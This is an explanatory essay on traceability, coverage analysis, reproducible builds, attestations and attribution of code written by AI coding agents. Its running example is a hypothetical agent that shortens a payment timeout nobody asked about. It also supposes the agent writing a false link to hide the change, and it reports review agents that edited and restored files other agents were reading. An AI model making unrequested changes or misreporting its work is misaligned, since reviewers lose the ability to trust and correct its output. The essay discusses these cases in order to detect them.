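A linked item can also be wrong. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows requirements and implementation as two overlapping areas. Unimplemented functions are only in the first area, and unspecified functions are only in the second. The overlap contains correct and incorrect functions, and telling them apart takes tests or an equivalence check. A check that refuses "at least 100" units would be in the overlap, so neither list would contain it.

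### Looking for code that no test runs

To get aircraft software approved, developers generally follow a standard called DO-178C. One of its methods for finding orphans is structural coverage analysis. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. If the tests exercise every requirement and some code still hasn't run, that code may be there for no reason. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* quotes the official rationale that the tests and the coverage analysis together give "a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions".

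Code that hasn't run is only a suspect. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software handbook, gives four explanations for it:

- The code does something essential, but nobody wrote the requirement.
- The requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test for it.
- Nothing needs the code.
- The code is for another configuration of the system.

Someone has to decide which explanation applies. If an engineer skips that step and writes a test just to run the leftover lines, the method fails, because coverage rises to 100% and the evidence of an orphan disappears.

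How much the method finds depends on what counts as covered. Suppose the agent had written this check:

```python
if order.total_units > 100 or order.country == "NO":
    raise OrderRejected("over 100 units")
```

A test with 101 units from Britain is refused, and one with 100 units from Britain goes through. Together they run every line and take both branches, so coverage is 100% by simple measures. For its most critical software, DO-178C requires a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage. Tests must show that each condition affects the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Here that takes a third test, with 100 units from Norway, which nothing in the instruction would lead anyone to write. The gap in coverage therefore reveals the unrequested condition. In a 1999 industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, 74% of respondents called the stricter measure's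 cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

Even this measure would miss the shorter timeout. Every test that makes a payment reads the setting, so the line counts as covered whether the number is 30 or 10. Coverage exposes extra code only if the tests written from the requirements don't run it.

### Code that the compiler adds

Engineers usually measure coverage on the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program, which may contain branches that the source doesn't. For level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, paragraph 6.4.4.2b of DO-178C requires engineers to verify separately that any code a compiler or linker adds is correct if they can't trace it directly to source statements. The standard's example is an array-bound check, a branch that stops the program from reading past the end of a list.

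Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* dates the requirement to 1992, but says that the earlier version of the standard left it out of its summary tables and that parts of the industry resisted it. Morton also notes that the added code doesn't always have to run in a test. Ideally an array-bound check never fires, because the design already keeps the index within bounds. The reviewer has to confirm that the check uses the right limits and tests the right variable, which she can do by reading it.

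Source items can also disappear during compilation. *Source code to object code traceability*, by LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, gives the example of defensive code. A programmer might store a value twice and compare the copies, in case a fault corrupts the memory. C's rules don't account for corrupted memory, so the compiler may treat the copies as always equal and remove the comparison. The comparison is then an unmet source, although it remains in the source code.

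A design and one or more levels of code lie between the requirements and the finished program, and functions can be added or lost at each stage. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Handbook* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007) uses five descriptions of a program: requirements, design, source code, object code and the final executable. A function can be present in or absent from each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The handbook compares coverage measured on the source code, the object code and the executable. Each measurement finds faults in some combinations that the others miss, so a reviewer can't rely on a single level, and for most combinations none of the three is guaranteed to find the fault.

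#### CAST-12

The standard doesn't explain how to find the added code. In 2002, a group of aviation regulators called the Certification Authorities Software Team published a position paper, CAST-12, that set out acceptable methods. Engineers could compare the whole program with its assembly listing, a readable form of the machine code, and look for code that the source statements don't require. Or they could compile a sample program containing the constructs their project uses and study that instead. CAST-12 is now defunct, and Rapita Systems, another toolmaker, says it is no longer publicly available. But guidance that accompanies DO-178C describes much the same choice.

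Most projects use samples. They can reuse the work as long as the compiler and its settings stay the same, which also gives them a reason not to update a compiler with known faults. Morton adds that the method assumes the compiler translates a construct the same way wherever it appears.

#### 344 samples for one Ada compiler

AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) applies the sampling method to one version of GNAT, the company's Ada compiler. AdaCore wrote a sample for each feature in the Ada reference manual that the project's rules allowed, then inspected the assembly code. It counted code as directly traceable if its structure matched the source, so that covering the source was enough to cover the object code. AdaCore paid particular attention to unexpected jumps and calls to outside routines.

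One sample returns `A rem B`, the remainder when A is divided by B. The source has no branches, but the compiled code does this:

```
if B = -1:  return 0
otherwise:  return A - (A / B) * B
```

The branch guards against an overflow. Dividing the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, by −1 gives a number one larger than the largest that fits. A test with 83 and 13 returns 5 and covers all of the source, but it never reaches the line that returns 0. AdaCore therefore wrote requirements for the operation, including one that the result must be 0 when B is −1. Its engineers confirmed that six test cases executed all eight instructions. The compiler omits the branch when A and B can hold only non-negative numbers.

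The untraceable code in the study's 344 samples led to 48 additional verifications, and all of the added code behaved as expected. AdaCore also combined features in 11 of the samples, for instance by nesting loops, and found nothing new. That supports the assumption Morton worries about, but a real program contains far more than 11 combinations.

AdaCore chose compiler options that minimize untraceable code, and one of them switches off all of Ada's built-in checks. The compiler therefore never generates the array-bound check, which is the standard's example of such code. This leaves a reviewer less to account for but removes a protection from the program, so the developers need another way to show that no index can go out of bounds.

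#### Measuring coverage on the machine code

Engineers can avoid some of this analysis by measuring coverage on the object code itself. The branch in `A rem B` would then show up as code that hadn't run. But the number of branches depends on the compiler. *Toward Rigorous Object-Code Coverage Criteria* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a small C function that turns grades into "pass" or "fail" and mishandles the invalid grade "e". Without optimisation, the compiled function has five conditional jumps, and covering them all requires a test with "e". Optimised for size, it has only one, which two tests can cover without using "e".

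Byun and colleagues also planted faults in several control programs. In one measurement, tests that covered every branch of the object code caught 53% of the faults in unoptimised code and 28% with the most aggressive optimisation. Full branch coverage of the object code can therefore be weak evidence that tests catch faults if the compiler has replaced branches with other instructions. The researchers propose counting those instructions as well, which made the measure less sensitive to the compiler in their preliminary results.

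#### Tracing every write

*Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska, 2015) describes RTT-STO, a tool that automatically compares source and object code. They developed it for an Airbus control system, and the certification authorities accepted the procedure for level A. The tool examines all of the project's code instead of a sample.

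Verified Systems International's *RTT-STO Product Whitepaper* (2016) explains the tool's four analyses. One compares the branches in the two versions. Another finds hidden calls to library functions, such as the call a compiler inserts when a 32-bit processor has to divide 64-bit numbers. A third checks that each variable gets the right amount of memory.

The last analysis traces every instruction that writes to memory back to the source code responsible for it. A test checks that the expected value arrived in the expected place but rarely that the rest of memory stayed the same, so a faulty compiler could insert a stray write without failing any test. The company that sells the tool says it proves more than 90% of memory accesses correct automatically on typical projects. The tool marks any access it can't prove correct as failed, and an engineer then examines it by hand, so a gap in the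 analysis creates extra work but doesn't let an untraceable write through.

### Stating what must stay the same

A stray write breaks a rule that programmers seldom write down, which is that everything else should stay as it was. In formal specification, a statement of this rule is called a frame condition. If W is the set of things a procedure may change, the condition is:

*for every v not in W, the value of v afterwards = the value of v before*

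This avoids the long specifications that Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter described, because the writer lists only W and the rule covers the rest. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a `modifies` clause names the existing objects that a method may change. Dafny rejects the method if it can't prove that all other existing objects stay the same.

For the order limit, the reviewer could set W to `orders.py` and `test_orders.py` before the agent starts. A simple program could then reject the edit to `settings.toml` without anyone judging what the edit was for. The frame is much coarser than a set of links, since it would allow any change inside `orders.py`. But the reviewer writes it before seeing the output, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to excuse a particular change. If the agent needs to edit a third file, it has to ask for permission.

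#### Plan, then apply

Engineers who manage cloud systems commonly get a list of changes before anything happens. In Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, they describe the servers, databases and settings they want. Terraform compares that description with what exists and prints a plan. If the shop kept its payment settings there, the plan for the agent's change might include:

```
# payment_gateway.shop will be updated in-place
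  ~ timeout_seconds = 30 -> 10

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The plan shows the reviewer O before anything is changed. It doesn't show whether anyone asked for the shorter timeout, so she still has to look for orphans herself, but she can do that before any customer loses a payment. If she approves, Terraform can apply the saved plan unless its record of the system has changed since the plan was made. Afterwards it normally compares the resulting values with the planned ones and reports an error if they differ. Some values, such as the address of a new server, don't exist until the plan is applied. The plan marks these "known after apply", and she approves them without seeing them.

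A second plan made after the change should show nothing left to do. However, Terraform checks only the resources it manages, so if a script had also created a server outside Terraform, the second plan would still show no changes.

### When the lists mislead

Some orphans are necessary. Without the extra branch in `A rem B`, the program could fail on one pair of numbers. Chilenski and Kurtz give a more common example from C++ and Java, where every new object needs a constructor, the code that sets it up. If the programmer doesn't write one, the compiler adds it. A rule that banned all orphans would reject a large share of ordinary programs.

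For code that the compiler adds, Rapita Systems recommends starting with a "derived requirement", which is what AdaCore effectively wrote for the remainder. Holloway explains in *Explicate ’78* that, despite its name, a derived requirement is a new requirement that does not come from a higher-level one. Developers have to pass such requirements back to the people responsible for the whole system, including its safety. The code then has a source that somebody other than the programmer has looked at.

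The same procedure would work in the shop. Suppose the agent had also made the shop refuse any order with no quantity, because the comparison with 100 would otherwise crash. The reviewer could add "refuse orders without a quantity" to S. Writing the rule down makes it clear that this is a business decision, and a colleague might prefer to ask the customer for the missing number. Adding "give up on payments after 10 seconds" would likewise show that the time limit is a business decision, and the people who run payments would probably object.

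A link can also point to a source so broad that it would cover any change. If the instruction had been "clean up the orders module", the agent could rename variables, delete functions and change the limit, and every edit would have a source. The reviewer would learn nothing from those links. She can test a link by trying to name a change that the source item would rule out. If she can't think of one, the link is no evidence that the change was wanted.

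Cleaning up code usually means leaving its behaviour unchanged, which is a frame condition. If the person who gave the instruction confirms they meant this, the reviewer can run the existing tests or an equivalence check on the old and new versions. Either check should catch a new limit but would pass a renamed variable. If the person wanted some behaviour to change, they need to list those changes separately.

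The hardest orphans to find are the ones that never reach O, such as a real order that the agent placed in the live shop. The reviewer could compare the shop's database before and after the run, but customers keep placing orders, and the agent's order may also have reached the warehouse and a bank. RTT-STO can account for every write because each one is an instruction in the object code, and the tool can read all of that code. For an agent with internet access, the reviewer has no complete list of possible effects to check. Removing that access is often easier than looking for everything the agent did with it. An agent that works on a copy of the shop, without a network connection, can't place a real order, so the reviewer doesn't have to think of every place where one might have left a trace.

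### Trusting the links

One objection is that the reviewer still has to trust whoever writes the links. If she doesn't trust the agent's changes, she has no reason to trust its account of them. The agent could falsely link the timeout to the order limit, and the list of orphans would still be empty because every change would have a link.

The objection is correct, but the links are easier to check than the original output. Each link is a claim about one source item and one change. If a link says "The order limit requires a 10-second payment timeout", the reviewer can reject it at a glance, or send it to someone who knows about payments, without reading the other files. Without the links, she would have to notice the timeout herself. If the agent leaves the link out, the timeout shows up as an orphan, with no link to a source, so to hide it the agent has to record a specific false statement.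 If there are hundreds of links, she may not have time to read them all, but she can start with the source items that account for the most output, since those are the most likely to be too broad.

This works only if O comes from something other than the writer of the links. The version-control system computes the diff, and RTT-STO reads the object code. If the agent also supplied the list of changes, as it does in a pull-request description, it could omit the timeout.

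The reviewer has to trust the source, as with an equivalence check. A report for the FAA on the argument behind DO-178C notes that the standard relies fundamentally on the system requirements and a separate safety process.

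## Showing that the version reviewed is the version used

Even if a reviewer accounts for every line of a change, the review isn't reliable evidence about the program customers are using if somebody built that program from other files. Custody, a term from the handling of legal evidence, means being able to show that the company built, shipped and ran the version that was reviewed.

If the shop runs the reviewed files directly, comparing hashes is enough. But most software goes through a build, which compiles the source code and packs the result into an installable file whose hash never matches the source's. An equivalence check could connect the two in principle, but it seldom succeeds on a whole program. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) observes that most people install compiled programs and that nobody, including the people who built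 them, really knows how these correspond to the source.

### Building the same file twice

A cheaper check is to repeat the build and see whether the same file comes out. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate identical copies, bit by bit. In practice it works like this:

1. The publisher fixes the inputs, meaning the exact revision of the source code and the exact version of every library.
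2. The publisher records the environment, such as the compiler version and its settings. Debian keeps this record in a `.buildinfo` file.
3. Somebody else recreates the environment on their own machine and follows the same instructions.
4. They compare their file with the published one, usually by hash.

If the files match, the recorded source and tools produce everything in the published one. Anyone who had inserted code on the publisher's build server would have had to insert the same code on the second machine. More rebuilders make this harder. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before it installs a package.

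OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* distinguishes a build that could be reproduced from one that somebody has independently reproduced. Only an independent reproduction is evidence about a particular file. A match still doesn't show that the compiler is correct, because a faulty pass that multiplies by 5 instead of 3 will make the same error on every machine.

### What makes two builds differ

Levsen's list of common causes of differences between builds has "timestamps" six times, then build paths, then everything else. Many tools write the current time into their output, so two untampered builds of the same source differ if they run a minute apart. The usual remedy is to set the environment variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a fixed time, typically the date of the last source change, for every tool to use instead.

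An operating system may list the files in a folder in any order, so a tool that packs them in that order can produce a different archive on each machine. Sorting the list first solves this. Debug information names the source files and often the build path, the folder they were in, so building the same code in `/home/mara/shop` and `/build/shop` gives different bytes. Compilers have options that replace the folder with a neutral name. In July 2026 Debian's volunteers added a category for a more obscure difference, output from the font editor FontForge that varies with the time zone.

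GNU's *Reproducible Builds* notes that tracking down even a harmless difference can take real work. A hash comparison gives no hint of what differs, and a compressed package hides it. The program diffoscope unpacks both files, and any archives inside them, converts compiled code and other binary formats to text where it can, and then shows the differences. For two copies of the shop's package, simplified output might look like this:

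```
shop_published.deb  /  shop_rebuilt.deb
└── data.tar.xz
    ├── version.txt
    │   - built 2026-06-03 14:02
    │   + built 2026-06-05 09:41
    └── settings.toml
        - payment_timeout_seconds = 10
        + payment_timeout_seconds = 30
```

The first difference is a timestamp. The second is a setting in the published package that the rebuild didn't produce, and somebody needs to find out why. Diffoscope displays both in the same way, so a person still has to tell them apart. Harmless differences are worth removing because a reviewer would soon stop looking if every package had a few.

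### How much software reproduces

Debian now rebuilds the packages it actually distributes, using the recorded environments. Levsen gave these figures in May 2026, when forky was the next release and trixie the current one:

| Packages | Reproduced | Source packages not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| forky, for 64-bit PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky, for any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| trixie, for 64-bit PCs | 95.6% | 803 |
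| trixie, for any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie security updates, for 64-bit PCs | 82.7% | 15 |

A separate Debian test deliberately varies the build environment to find packages that are sensitive to it. In that test, Reproducible Builds listed 95.4% of forky's packages for 64-bit PCs as reproducible and 3.3% as not reproducible. Most of the rest failed to build. The earlier figures matter more for custody because they concern the files people install.

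Debian's software now keeps a package out of the next release's testing area if it is new and unreproducible, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is. *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026) reported the rule the month it was introduced, but the headline goes too far, because the release team can grant exceptions and older unreproducible packages can stay for now. On one computer in Levsen's slides, 60 of the 2,268 installed packages (under 3%) were unreproducible, but an attacker may need only one.

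Debian controls its own build process, and most other publishers' software reproduces far less often. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that Python's packaging system has no defined way to make builds reproducible. Jens Dietrich and colleagues tested two automatic rebuilding tools on 12,180 popular Python releases and got identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time, according to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026). They then wrote rules for ignoring differences that don't matter. Where the source files matched, these rules let them treat 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds as equivalent, though a reviewer who accepts those results is also trusting the rules.

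Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Another study in the July report tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app catalogue F-Droid had already reproduced once. Only 83% still built, and most of the failures happened because a library was no longer available. Of the versions that did build, 94% came out identical. It is therefore safer to rebuild a version when it comes out than to wait until someone doubts it.

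### Which source, and which compiler

Rebuilding a file from its source shows where the file came from, but not that anybody reviewed the source. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression package used across Linux. The release archives of two versions contained a build script that differed from the project's public repository, so people who read only the repository could not have seen everything that went into the build. Rebuilding from the same archives would have reproduced the backdoor.

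The missing check compares the release archive with the repository. Projects usually label the commit, or saved version, that a release came from, but the label can be absent or wrong. VCAligner, a tool by Yan Li and colleagues that the July report also covers, matches file contents instead. On 2,984 Python packages, relying on labels seemed to work for 85%, but the other 15% left auditors with more than 10.3 million commits to search. Matching by content cut that to under 65,000. The tool also separates files whose contents changed from files that exist only in the release, so a reviewer can investigate the latter.

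A tampered compiler is harder to rule out. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. If somebody has tampered with the compiled copy, it can add unwanted behaviour to the programs it compiles, including the next version of the compiler, even when their source code is clean. Reading the source is therefore not enough to trust the compiled result unless the reader has some other reason to trust the compiler. Reproducible builds don't remove the problem, because rebuilders who all use the same bad compiler will all get the same bad file.

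David A. Wheeler's reply, published in 2005 and extended in a 2009 dissertation, is called diverse double-compiling. Let *A* be the compiled compiler under suspicion, *s* its source code and *T* a second compiler from an unrelated origin. Write *C(s)* for the file that compiler *C* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, *A* reproduces itself when it compiles its own source, so *A(s) = A*. The test has two steps and a comparison:

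*B₁ = T(s)*

*B₂ = B₁(s)*

*pass if B₂ = A, bit for bit*

*B₁* and *A* normally contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But both are supposed to be translations of *s*, so they should write the same file when given the same input. *B₂* is therefore identical to *A* if *A* is a faithful translation of *s*. If *A* has been copying something that isn't in *s* into the compilers it builds, *B₂* won't contain it and so won't match *A*.

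The argument assumes that *T* translates *s* correctly and does not contain the same tampering as *A*, though *T* can have other faults. It also assumes that compiling *s* is deterministic, so a stray timestamp in the output would spoil the test, and that the computer running the test and the program comparing the files are trustworthy. Nobody can prove that two compilers have no tampering in common, but an attacker would have had to tamper with both, and a reviewer can repeat the test with a third. Wheeler applied the method successfully to GCC, and it also detected deliberate tampering in a Lisp compiler. If *A* passes, it matches *s*, so *s* is worth reading.

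### What a signed statement binds together

Most users won't rebuild anything. They can instead rely on an attestation, a signed statement that a named party performed a given step on given inputs. A widely used format comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Simplified, a statement about the shop's package would be:

```
subject:         shop_1.4.deb, SHA-256 hash 7c1e...
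predicate type:  build provenance
predicate:       source   shop repository, commit 4b7d...
                 builder  the company's hosted build service
                 steps    build instructions in release.yml
```

The statement's subject identifies a file by its hash, the predicate makes a claim about that file, and the predicate type specifies how to read the claim. A signature covers all three. If somebody attaches the statement to another file, the hash won't match, and if they change the commit in the statement, the signature won't verify.

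How much the claim is worth depends on how easily someone could forge it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades this. Version 1.2, from November 2025, has separate tracks for builds and for source code:

| Level | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Build 0 | nothing |
| Build 1 | a record of how the package was built exists, but it may be easy to forge |
| Build 2 | a hosted build service made the record and signed it |
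| Build 3 | the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build steps |
| Source 1 | the code is under version control |
| Source 2 | the service keeps the branch's history intact and issues a record for each revision |
| Source 3 | the service enforces the organisation's own technical rules for changes |
| Source 4 | two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch |

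None of these levels covers whether the code does what anyone wanted. If the shop builds the agent's commit at Build level 3, the build gets a valid attestation with the 10-second payment timeout in it. A signature shows that the holder of a key signed those exact bytes, but not that the claim is true or that the signer looked at the code. Cannon cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, where intruders added code during the build. The company then shipped that code in updates with valid signatures.

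Researchers disagree about whether rebuilding or attestation gives the stronger guarantee. Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz build the images for the security tool DevGuard on two separate platforms and compare the hashes, which they consider stronger evidence against tampering than provenance alone. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki object that a rebuild can't show whether the original build used the intended tools, and might repeat a compromised build. They would record which files the build opened. Reproducible Builds summarises both papers. Each kind of evidence can catch problems the other misses, so a reviewer of important software has reason to want both. Rebuilding exposes a build service that misreports its output. A record of the tools is more useful when a compiler is later found to be bad, because it shows which packages that compiler produced.

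### A reviewer that edited the files

The files under review can also change during the review itself. Qwen Code is a coding agent from Alibaba, and Qwen's *Code Review* describes a command that starts nine review agents in parallel on a temporary copy of a pull request. In issue 15507 on the project's public tracker, filed on 25 October 2026, the contributor yiliang114 reported four test runs of such reviews. In three of them, an agent changed a file under review to see how the code would behave, then restored it. According to The Daily AI Pulse's *An AI code reviewer can change the evidence* (2026), Git showed no changes at the end of each run.

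Meanwhile, other agents were reading the same copy. Suppose one agent reviewing the shop's pull request sets the payment timeout back to 30 seconds to see whether a slow test passes. A second agent opens `settings.toml`, finds 30 and reports no problem. The first agent then restores the value to 10. The final files and their hashes match the pull request, but the second agent has approved a setting that isn't in it. The issue doesn't show that any agent read an altered file, and four runs are too few to tell how common the edits are.

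The remedy is to tie each file read to a fixed commit. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so the command `git show 4b7d...:settings.toml`, with the full identifier, retrieves the file as it was in that commit, even if the working copy has changed. An approval can name the same identifier. The Daily AI Pulse adds that the review system has to route the agents' reads this way and record them, since an instruction in a prompt wouldn't enforce it. Tests still run on working files, so an agent that experiments needs a separate copy that no other reviewer is reading.

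## Linking code written by AI agents to the instructions behind it

An approval that names a commit settles which text the reviewer approved, but not who or what wrote it. To find the origin of a line, programmers normally use `git blame`, a Git command that shows the last commit to change each line, along with its author and date. If Mara gave the agent its instruction and then committed the result, the command would show something like this:

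```
4b7d...  Mara  2026-06-03  if order.total_units > 100:
4b7d...  Mara  2026-06-03      raise OrderRejected("over 100 units")
4b7d...  Mara  2026-06-03  payment_timeout_seconds = 10
```

Mara typed one sentence, and the agent wrote all three lines. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026) points out that the line history gives the name of whoever operated the agent. The history doesn't show which model wrote a line or which conversation it came from. Some agents mark the whole commit. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, adds "Made with Cursor" to the agent's commits by default, but users and administrators can turn this off. The mark also wouldn't separate the agent's lines from any Mara wrote herself in the same commit.

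### The Agent Trace draft

In January 2026 Cursor proposed a common format for recording which lines came from which conversation. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a record that, in simplified form, would look like this for the shop:

```
version     0.1.0
id          550e8400...
timestamp   2026-06-03 14:30
vcs         git, revision 4b7d...
tool        name and version of the agent
files
  orders.py
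    conversation   address of the stored conversation
    contributor    ai, with the name of the model
    ranges         lines 41-42
  settings.toml
    conversation   the same address
    contributor    ai, with the name of the model
    ranges         line 12
```

A record must have a version, an identifier, a time and a list of files with line ranges. The revision, the contributor ("human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown") and the address of the conversation are optional, so a tool can follow the format without giving a reviewer a way to find the instruction.

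The draft's stated non-goals are tracking legal ownership or the model's training data, judging code quality, and requiring a particular interface. Each tool decides where to store the records.

In late November 2026 the draft's website still showed version 0.1.0, a request for comments dated January, so the draft doesn't seem to have progressed. The schema requires a two-part version number such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject the draft's own examples. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommended that teams using coding agents assess tools based on the format, and mentioned early support from the agents Cline and OpenCode and from a tool called Git AI.

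### When commits and line numbers change

To look up a line, a program uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, finds the record for that commit and file, and looks for the range that contains the line. This fails if the record refers to a different commit. Programmers often rewrite their recent history before sharing it, by amending the last commit, rebasing a series of commits onto a newer version of the code, or squashing several commits into one. The rewritten commits get new identifiers, but the records keep the old ones. Cursor leaves rebases and merges for implementers to work out.

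The link can be wrong even if nobody rewrites anything. Agents edit files before anyone commits them, so a program that looks up the current Git commit right after an edit gets the previous one. Classmethod avoided this by using Jujutsu, a version-control system that gives each change an identifier as soon as work on it starts and keeps that identifier when the change is amended or rebased. Squashing one change into another still leaves records pointing to a change that no longer exists, and the draft doesn't define which part keeps the record when a developer splits a change in two.

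Line numbers can shift as well. In Classmethod's trial, an agent wrote lines 1 to 6 of a file and a person then added a function at the end, so the recorded range stayed correct. It would have been wrong if the person had inserted the function among the agent's lines. The draft allows a record to include a hash of the text in each range, so that a program can find the text after it moves, but Cursor's sample implementation didn't write hashes at the time of the trial. Even with a hash, reformatting one line of a 25-line range would break the link for all 25.

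Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, repairs its links after each rewrite of the commit history. It marks lines as AI-written after each tool call that edits a file, then stores the marks in a Git note, a short text that Git attaches to a commit without changing the commit's identifier. After a rebase, it goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the original ones. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that several teams lost notes or got wrong ones after squashes and rebases. The developers have since rewritten the repair code and now test it with random sequences of history changes.

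An agent's edit can also go unrecorded. Git AI relies on agents to report their edits instead of guessing authorship from the style of the code. When Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed the names or formats of their editing tools, some of their edits went untracked until Git AI's developers noticed. The absence of an AI label is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a line.

### How Tracybot follows a change

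Tracybot, which Albu and colleagues described in November 2026, also uses Git notes, but it keeps more of the conversation. It works like this:

1. Just before the agent edits any files, Tracybot saves a hidden snapshot of the developer's work. It saves another right after the edit, so the difference between the two contains only the agent's changes.
2. It stores the relevant prompts and replies with the second snapshot.
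3. When the developer commits, it attaches a note that links the commit to its chain of snapshots. The copy it shares with colleagues includes only snapshots of files in the commit, so abandoned experiments stay on the developer's machine.
4. If the developer later amends or rebases the commit, Tracybot merges the chains and attaches a note to the new commit.
5. When somebody clicks on a line in the editor, it follows the line back through the commits and snapshots and shows the conversation.

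People often discuss a change with an agent before asking for it, so Tracybot groups the prompt that triggered an edit with the planning prompts before it, the agent's replies and the resulting changes. Albu and colleagues call this group a Tasklet. The agent OpenCode has separate modes for planning and building, which Tracybot uses to identify where planning ends. Claude Code and Codex don't provide this information, so Tracybot treats up to five earlier prompts as planning if they came from the same session and changed no files.

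#### When a human edit ends the agent's attribution

If a developer fixes the spacing in an agent's code, the agent should presumably still count as its author. If she rewrites the logic, it shouldn't. Tracybot decides by comparing the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a similarity score from research on machine translation. Above 0.75, the attribution stays as it was. For two texts of the same length, the standard form of the score is:

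*BLEU = (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)*

Here *pₙ* is the share of sequences of *n* tokens in the new version that also occur in the old one, and a token is a word, number or symbol. Suppose Mara changes `>` to `>=` in `if order.total_units > 100:`, and the program splits this line into seven tokens. Then:

*(6/7 · 4/6 · 2/5 · 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.49*

The line would now count as Mara's. If she made the same edit in the middle of a 20-token block, the score would be:

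*(19/20 · 17/19 · 15/18 · 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86*

The agent would still count as the author. The exact BLEU scores depend on how the program splits up the code, but in both cases the edit makes the shop refuse orders for exactly 100 units. BLEU measures how much of the text stays the same, so it is a poor guide to whether the code still behaves the same way.

#### What the evaluation covered

Albu and colleagues demonstrated an early version of Tracybot to a focus group of five practitioners and two students, then surveyed 24 people about a later version. The survey showed screenshots of five cases in which a person had edited an agent's code or an agent had edited a person's. In four of the cases, more than 83% of respondents agreed with Tracybot's attribution. In the paper, they took this as support for the threshold. But in a June thesis on the same survey, they concluded from the fifth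 case that an arbitrary similarity threshold isn't a reliable way to judge whether a change is significant. The BLEU example above supports that conclusion.

On a six-point scale, 17 of the 24 respondents rated the interface at least 4 for being intuitive, and 21 rated Tasklets at least 4 for representing the developer's intent clearly. Most respondents were students, and 14 had less than a year of professional experience. The survey relied on screenshots, so it didn't measure whether Tracybot helps anyone review code. It also described only the OpenCode version, where the planning mode is explicit, so the ratings don't cover the five-prompt rule for Claude Code and Codex.

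### What each tool links a line to

Albu and colleagues compare Tracybot with three other tools. Cursor Blame, a feature of Cursor's editor, links a line to a whole session with the agent. According to Cursor, it shows a summary of the conversation, not the full text, and is available only on the Enterprise plan. PromptTrace links each line to the single prompt that introduced it. The comparison, from October 2026, lists Git AI as linking to a session too, but Git AI had announced in May, in *Sessions v2 and Cursor background agents* (2026), that it had started linking each line to the exact tool call that produced it. It called links to sessions alone "too low-res to be useful".

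*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) links code to failed tests rather than to a conversation. One language model writes a program, the same or another model writes tests, and the first model repairs whatever fails. The system links each repaired piece of code to the failed test, the error text and the model's explanation. In an example with Roman numerals, the program had turned 4 into IIII, and the repaired numeral table links to the test that expected IV.

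To see how these units differ, suppose Mara had talked to the agent before it changed anything:

1. "Why do some payments take almost 30 seconds?"
2. "The warehouse can't pack more than 100 units a day. How could we stop larger orders?" The agent suggests refusing them or splitting them over several days.
3. "Go with the first option."

The agent then adds the order limit and its test, and shortens the payment timeout. A reviewer who asks about the timeout line would find:

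| Tool | Unit | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| PromptTrace | one prompt | "Go with the first option" and the diff |
| Tracybot | planning and build prompts | all three prompts and the agent's replies |
| Cursor Blame | session | a summary of the whole conversation |
| Git AI | tool call within a session | the edit that changed 30 to 10 |
| TraceCoder | test failure | a failed test, if one led to the edit |

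The prompt "Go with the first option" doesn't explain the order limit by itself. A whole session, on the other hand, can contain too much. If Mara had spent the afternoon on ten other tasks in the same session, the reviewer would have to work out which messages mattered, or trust a summary that may leave out the rejected option. The Tasklet works well for the order limit because it includes the second prompt, which contains both the reason and the alternatives. But if Mara had asked six unrelated questions between the second and third prompts, the five-prompt rule would have dropped the reason and kept unrelated questions.

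The timeout is harder to link to an instruction. In the first prompt, Mara only asked a question about slow payments, but a reviewer who sees it in the Tasklet could easily conclude that she wanted a shorter timeout. The question may have led the agent to change the setting, but the agent might also have changed it to make the test finish sooner, or copied the number from another file. The record shows that the prompt came before the edit, which doesn't prove that the prompt caused it. As with an opaque step in a data pipeline, the reviewer could remove the prompt and run the agent again. But an agent can write different code each time, so the reviewer would need many runs to learn much about one line.

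TraceCoder's links are closer to causes, because the system gives the model a specific failure to repair. But most of the code has no link, including any code that was right the first time. Across 30 small Python tasks, an average of 30% of the pieces had a link, compared with about 21% in 20 tasks with a different model. Both figures are rough, since several programs that needed no further repair rounds still had links for a quarter of their pieces.

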